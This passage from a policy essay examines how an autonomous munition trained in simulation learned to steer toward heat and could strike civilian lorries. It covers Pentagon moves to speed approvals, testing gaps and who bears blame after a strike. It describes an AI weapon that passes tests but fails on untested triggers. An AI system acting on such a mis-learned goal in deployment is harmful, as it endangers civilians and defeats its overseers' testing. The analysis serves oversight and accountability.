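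Richard and colleagues doubt that the method carries over easily from cars, because a battlefield is harder to describe in advance and an enemy will try to change it. For example, refugees might drive into an area that was empty in the morning, or satellite jamming could give the munition a false position. The certifier also has to choose which conditions to restrict, and a ban on flying in rain would not prevent a failure triggered by lorries. If the restrictions are wide enough to cover every unknown trigger, the armed force may have no use for the weapon.

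Restriction still seems the safest starting point, because it can prevent harm before anyone understands the network. Hazard lists and graded measures can then justify relaxing it one condition at a time. A readable objective provides useful records, but on its own it is a weak reason to relax any restriction.

### The cost of waiting

All four responses take time, and in 2026 the Pentagon has been trying to shorten approvals. According to ExecutiveGov, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September to speed up the use of counter-drone systems. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless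 a material change creates new risk.

A corrected version of the guidance followed on 5 November. It directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

The memorandum covers defences against drones and does not relax the rules for a munition that attacks ground vehicles. Its reasoning has some merit, since a base without defences can lose people while officials wait for more tests. But some counter-drone weapons could have the same problem as the munition. An interceptor trained where every drone in the air was hostile might chase a friendly one. Tests without friendly drones would suggest that the risk was low, which would support an interim approval. If the armed force then moved the interceptor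 to a busier area, officials might disagree about whether the move was a material change, since the machine itself would be the same.

The records will also be uneven, because a refusal produces a signed explanation and a report to the task force, while an untested trigger produces no paperwork until it causes an accident. An official weighing the two will have much better evidence of the harm from waiting than of the risk of going ahead.

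The Pentagon also wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, Vincent reports, which adds to the pressure. In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises and combat have an advantage over a simulator because they can expose a weapon to conditions its developers never imagined. But the munition would look excellent in an exercise where all the radar vehicles have running generators, and combat would reveal the trigger only after the munition had killed someone.

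Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that competition with China could lead the military to neglect testing and then discover in battle that its systems do not work as intended, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, wrote that the Pentagon's independent test office was losing many of its most seasoned civilian testers. Schmidt had approved *DoD Manual 5000.101* as head of that office. Finding an unknown trigger depends heavily on someone thinking of the right scene, so losing experienced testers may matter more here than in routine tests.

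### Does a wrong goal explain an accident?

After a strike, an inquiry might conclude that the munition had the wrong goal. That would identify a cause, since a munition that was not attracted to heat would not have hit the lorry. But the strike would also not have happened if the developers had included cold generators in the simulator, the certifier had required a flight past a hot lorry, or the commander had chosen an area without a road.

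The munition steers toward heat because of decisions its developers made. If the inquiry stops at the munition's goal, it will explain the flight path without examining those decisions. The word "goal" may encourage this, because people usually blame whoever has a bad goal, even though a munition cannot be held accountable or compensate the driver's family.

An inquiry can protect somebody from blame even if it avoids the word "goal". It can say "the sensor could not distinguish the vehicles", which makes the strike sound like the result of an unavoidable limit of the technology, or "the operator chose an unsuitable area", which places all the blame on the commander.

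A finding that the munition pursued heat could help to hold the right people responsible. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that when a system takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The finding fits that shift, since nobody on the battlefield made the munition steer toward heat. The commander's share of the blame depends on what they knew. A commander who had read "steers to hotter objects within 2 kilometres" and still sent the munition along a busy road would be much more to blame than one who had read only "no failures in 300 flights".

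An inquiry should therefore treat the munition's tendency as something to explain, and put questions to people:

- Did the developers check what else the radar vehicles in the simulator had in common?
- Did the testers try to separate those features from the intended target?
- Did the certifier know that no test flight had included a hot lorry?
- Had anyone told the commander?

These questions are easier to answer if someone has already recorded the gaps in the evidence. Richard and colleagues propose that where testers cannot produce evidence, a specific person or office should take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. Under the counter-drone memorandum, every obstacle to approval already has an owner and a deadline. An armed force could do the same for every untested condition. An officer would then have to sign the sentence "We have not flown this munition near civilian vehicles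 with running engines" before anyone launched it.
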